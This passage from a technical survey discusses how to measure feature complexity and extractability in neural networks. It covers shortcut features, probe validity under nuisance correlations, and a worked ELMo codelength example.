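For predictivities of 85% and 90%, *μ* is 1.04 and 1.28, so amplifying the less predictive feature about 1.24 times is enough to offset its lower predictivity. The proof uses a quadratic approximation of the network's kernel and assumes little spread within each class. The difference between the features also first appears in a ninth derivative, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

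V-information does not easily explain this experiment's result. The input is a weighted sum of two fixed directions, so a linear probe with unrestricted weights recovers both hidden numbers exactly, whatever their amplification. *R²* is therefore 1 for both features, yet networks rely much more on one. A probe with a limit on its weights, or one trained by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, would probably recover the amplified feature more easily. Hermann and colleagues did not test this, because they set availability themselves rather than measuring it with a probe.

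In images, size can replace amplification. A ResNet18 learned to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the class. It relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues also used the Waterbirds data set, which combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of land or water. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those birds, which supports the claim that availability was responsible.

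*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability, which proved hard to separate from predictivity because a shortcut's score rose with its correlation with the label. On Waterbirds, the score could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another. A researcher who suspects several shortcuts should therefore test them one at a time, on data in which the others do not predict the label.

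### Extractability and performance in search models

If extractable information is useful in general, models with more of it should perform better. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this on dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors best match the query. They trained 25 retrievers from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Using biographies, they measured how well a probe could extract a person's gender and occupation. Their score, compression, is the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength, so a score of 1 means the probe did not shorten the code.

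Retrieval training made gender and occupation more extractable than they were in BERT. Compression rose by 9% to 47% for gender and by 19% to 38% for occupation, depending on the seed. Compression did not correlate with performance on Natural Questions or MS MARCO, two widely used sets of search queries, but it correlated strongly with performance on a small set of questions that specify a gender, such as one about a country's first female prime minister.

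Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then removed gender from the vectors with a linear projection, which lowered gender's compression to 1.4. Performance fell by 5 points on the gendered questions and stayed the same on other questions about people, so the retrievers used the information, but few benchmark queries need it. The gap between questions about men and questions about women did not change, so the system's representation of gender did not cause that bias, even though gender was easy to extract.

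They also infer that the retrievers are less likely than BERT to use gender as a shortcut for occupation, because the ratio between the two compressions fell. They do not test this inference, which relies on Lovering and colleagues' result. The ratio is also hard to interpret because compression is measured against a uniform code, which ignores how common each label is. In their Wikipedia data, 85% of the people are men, so a code that uses only this share and not the vectors has a compression of 1.6. In their main data set, which is 55% male, such a code has a compression of about 1.01.

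### Equal roles, unequal representations

Researchers often treat the strength of a feature in a network's activations as a sign of its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this can be misleading. They trained networks to compute several independent features, each through its own output, so that every feature had the same role. In the simplest case, a network with four hidden layers computed the value of one input bit and the parity of four others, both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

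Each feature's strength was the share of variance explained when predicting the activations from the feature's value, the reverse of what a probe does. In the last hidden layer, the single bit explained far more variance than the parity. The bit's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the parity.

The gap arises partly because the network learns the single bit before the parity. Teaching it the parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to come from the many ways to compute a parity. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues taught the parity first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four bits.

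A feature can account for little of the variance and still matter to the output. In a network that computed both a single bit and a parity, shifting the activations along one feature's direction changed the output for that feature and not for the other, and a smaller shift was enough for the parity. Other methods that depend on variance can miss such a feature entirely. When only the two directions of greatest variance were kept, the network's output was still perfect for the single bit, but it was at chance for the parity until at least four were kept. Measures of similarity between networks had the same bias. Two networks that both computed parities could look less alike than either did to a network that computed only single bits.

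For *K* in particular, rescaling every feature to unit variance stops the score from penalising weakly represented features, but it cannot recover features that the dictionary missed because they contribute so little to the activations.

The preference for simple features has exceptions. With dropout and the Adam optimiser, the fully trained network slightly favoured the harder feature. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest feature to learn. The preference changed again with binary labels and more objects. Frequency also mattered, since features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Variance explained is therefore a poor substitute for a complexity score, but it can still affect what later classifiers learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these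 representations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When those predictions were reliable, the classifiers relied more on the easier feature.

### Probes that read something else

A complexity score is also wrong if the probe reads a different feature from the one named in its label. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let *T* be the target and *N* a nuisance (another attribute that may be correlated with the target), each equal to 0 or 1. A probe that outputs *T* + 0.5*N* ranks every positive example above every negative one, as does a probe that outputs *T*. Both have perfect accuracy, but only the first probe's output changes when *N* changes.

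To see how often this happens, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes per setting on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples. He then used texts edited to change only the nuisance and measured how far each probe's score moved, as a share of the gap between the two target classes. The table gives the range among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best.

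| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service in a restaurant | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For some of the Qwen probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. Accuracy did not help to identify the bad probes, since its rank correlation with sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. This sensitivity came mainly from the probes' training data. First-person words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the probes came to depend on them when they were correlated with sentiment in the training sample. Without that correlation, most of the systematic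 effect disappeared, though some remained for the restaurant reviews.

Suppose we sample the data so that an eleventh bit matches the parity of the first ten 90% of the time. The V-information about the parity, measured with a logistic probe on the raw bits, then rises from zero to 0.53 bit because the probe can read the eleventh bit. The parity now scores as less complex, although it is as hard to compute from the first ten bits as before.

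Klein also tested a remedy that requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. He chose the probe with the best accuracy on development examples where the target and the nuisance disagree. The candidates included probes from which he had projected out the nuisance. On the Qwen model, this selection lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34 for the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 for the occupations, and reduced AUROC by less than 0.01. The test covers only nuisances named in advance. The language model that wrote most of the edits was also one of the two judges that checked them, and Klein notes that the two judges agreed only poorly to moderately.

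### How recent the evidence is

The studies described here have tested the link between codelength and shortcuts only on old models. Lovering and colleagues used pretrained transformers from 2018 and 2019, and Cruz and colleagues changed the training method but kept GPT-2. The result is a good reason to try codelength on a new model, but it may not predict shortcuts there.

The findings about retrieval come from BERT-sized models with a single architecture. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. In 2024, Fel and colleagues studied a ResNet50 and found a broadly compatible pattern in features that nobody had chosen in advance. Hermann and colleagues saw the effect of backgrounds in ImageNet-pretrained networks too, and the 2026 work on shortcuts used the same bird images again. Klein's models are the most recent, but they date from 2024 and have only 7 and 9 billion parameters.

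### A procedure for choosing and running a measure

1. **State the question.** "How complex is this feature?" is too vague to pick a measure. "Will fine-tuning make the model rely on the background instead of the bird?" is specific enough.
2. **Pick the measure that counts the relevant resource.** The choices for three common questions follow this list.
3. **Prepare the labels.** Use the same number of examples and the same share of positives for every feature, rescale real-valued features to unit variance, and break correlations with easier attributes.
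4. **Run two baselines.** Train the same probe on random labels, and then on the same network with untrained weights.
5. **Vary the probe family or the budget.** Two or three types of probe and several sizes of data set are usually enough to find a ranking that reverses.
6. **Report the curve with the score.** Give the loss at each data size or the *R²* at each layer, along with the probe, the training settings and the spread over random seeds.

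A suitable way to predict shortcuts is to compare the online codelengths of the two candidate features in the model before it is fine-tuned. The comparison should preserve each feature's natural scale in the activations, because amplifying a feature affects what networks learn, and an unrestricted linear probe cannot detect amplification. How well each feature predicts the label has to be measured separately.

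Layers are best compared by their loss-data curves, summarised with codelength or, if the data sets differ in size, with surplus description length. Accuracy is often too close to its ceiling to distinguish between layers.

To locate where a network computes a feature, researchers can first find the earliest layer where the feature is readable, using both a linear probe and a probe that matches what the next layer can compute. They can then change the feature's value at that layer and check whether the output changes, which a probe alone cannot show.

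The untrained-network and random-label baselines check for different problems. If a feature is just as easy to extract from the untrained network, training did not make it accessible. Lampinen and colleagues' single bit, for instance, was linearly decodable with at least 98% accuracy before training. If random labels are nearly as easy to extract as the real ones, the probe may be memorising items. The random-label check works only if the random labels recur across examples.

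### An example: two layers of ELMo

Suppose we want to know which of ELMo's two recurrent layers makes parts of speech easier to learn. ELMo is old, but researchers have published nearly every number the procedure requires.

Codelength is a better measure than accuracy because the layers differ very little in accuracy, and their order by accuracy can change with the random seed. In Voita and Titov's first experiment, the online codelength was 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second, which is 20% more.

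With random word tags, the codes took 515 and 717 kilobits. Both are several times the length of the codes for real tags, so the probe is not just memorising words. But the second layer's code is 39% longer than the first's, compared with 20% longer for real tags. As Hewitt and Liang suggested, the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which may explain part of its advantage on real tags. Identifying words easily can't be all that makes a layer good for this task, because the context-free word vectors have the shortest code for random tags and the longest for real ones. Repeating the comparison on words that never occur in the probe's training sentences would help to show how much of the first layer's advantage comes from word identity.

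The untrained baseline comes from a second experiment with more labels. The code was 462 kilobits long using the word vectors, 294 using the first recurrent layer with random weights, and 192 using that layer after training. The layer with random weights accounts for more than half of the improvement over the word vectors. Without this baseline, one could easily credit the whole improvement to training.

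Changing the probe's size, the random seed or the amount of data did not reverse the order of the two layers, but the amount of data did affect the size of the difference. In Whitney and colleagues' measurements, the second layer's code was 1% longer with 461 examples and 24% longer with 474,838.

A fair report would state that parts of speech are easier to learn from the first layer with many labels, but that the layers are nearly tied with a few hundred labels. It would include both loss curves and note that some of the gap may arise because words are easier to identify from the first layer.
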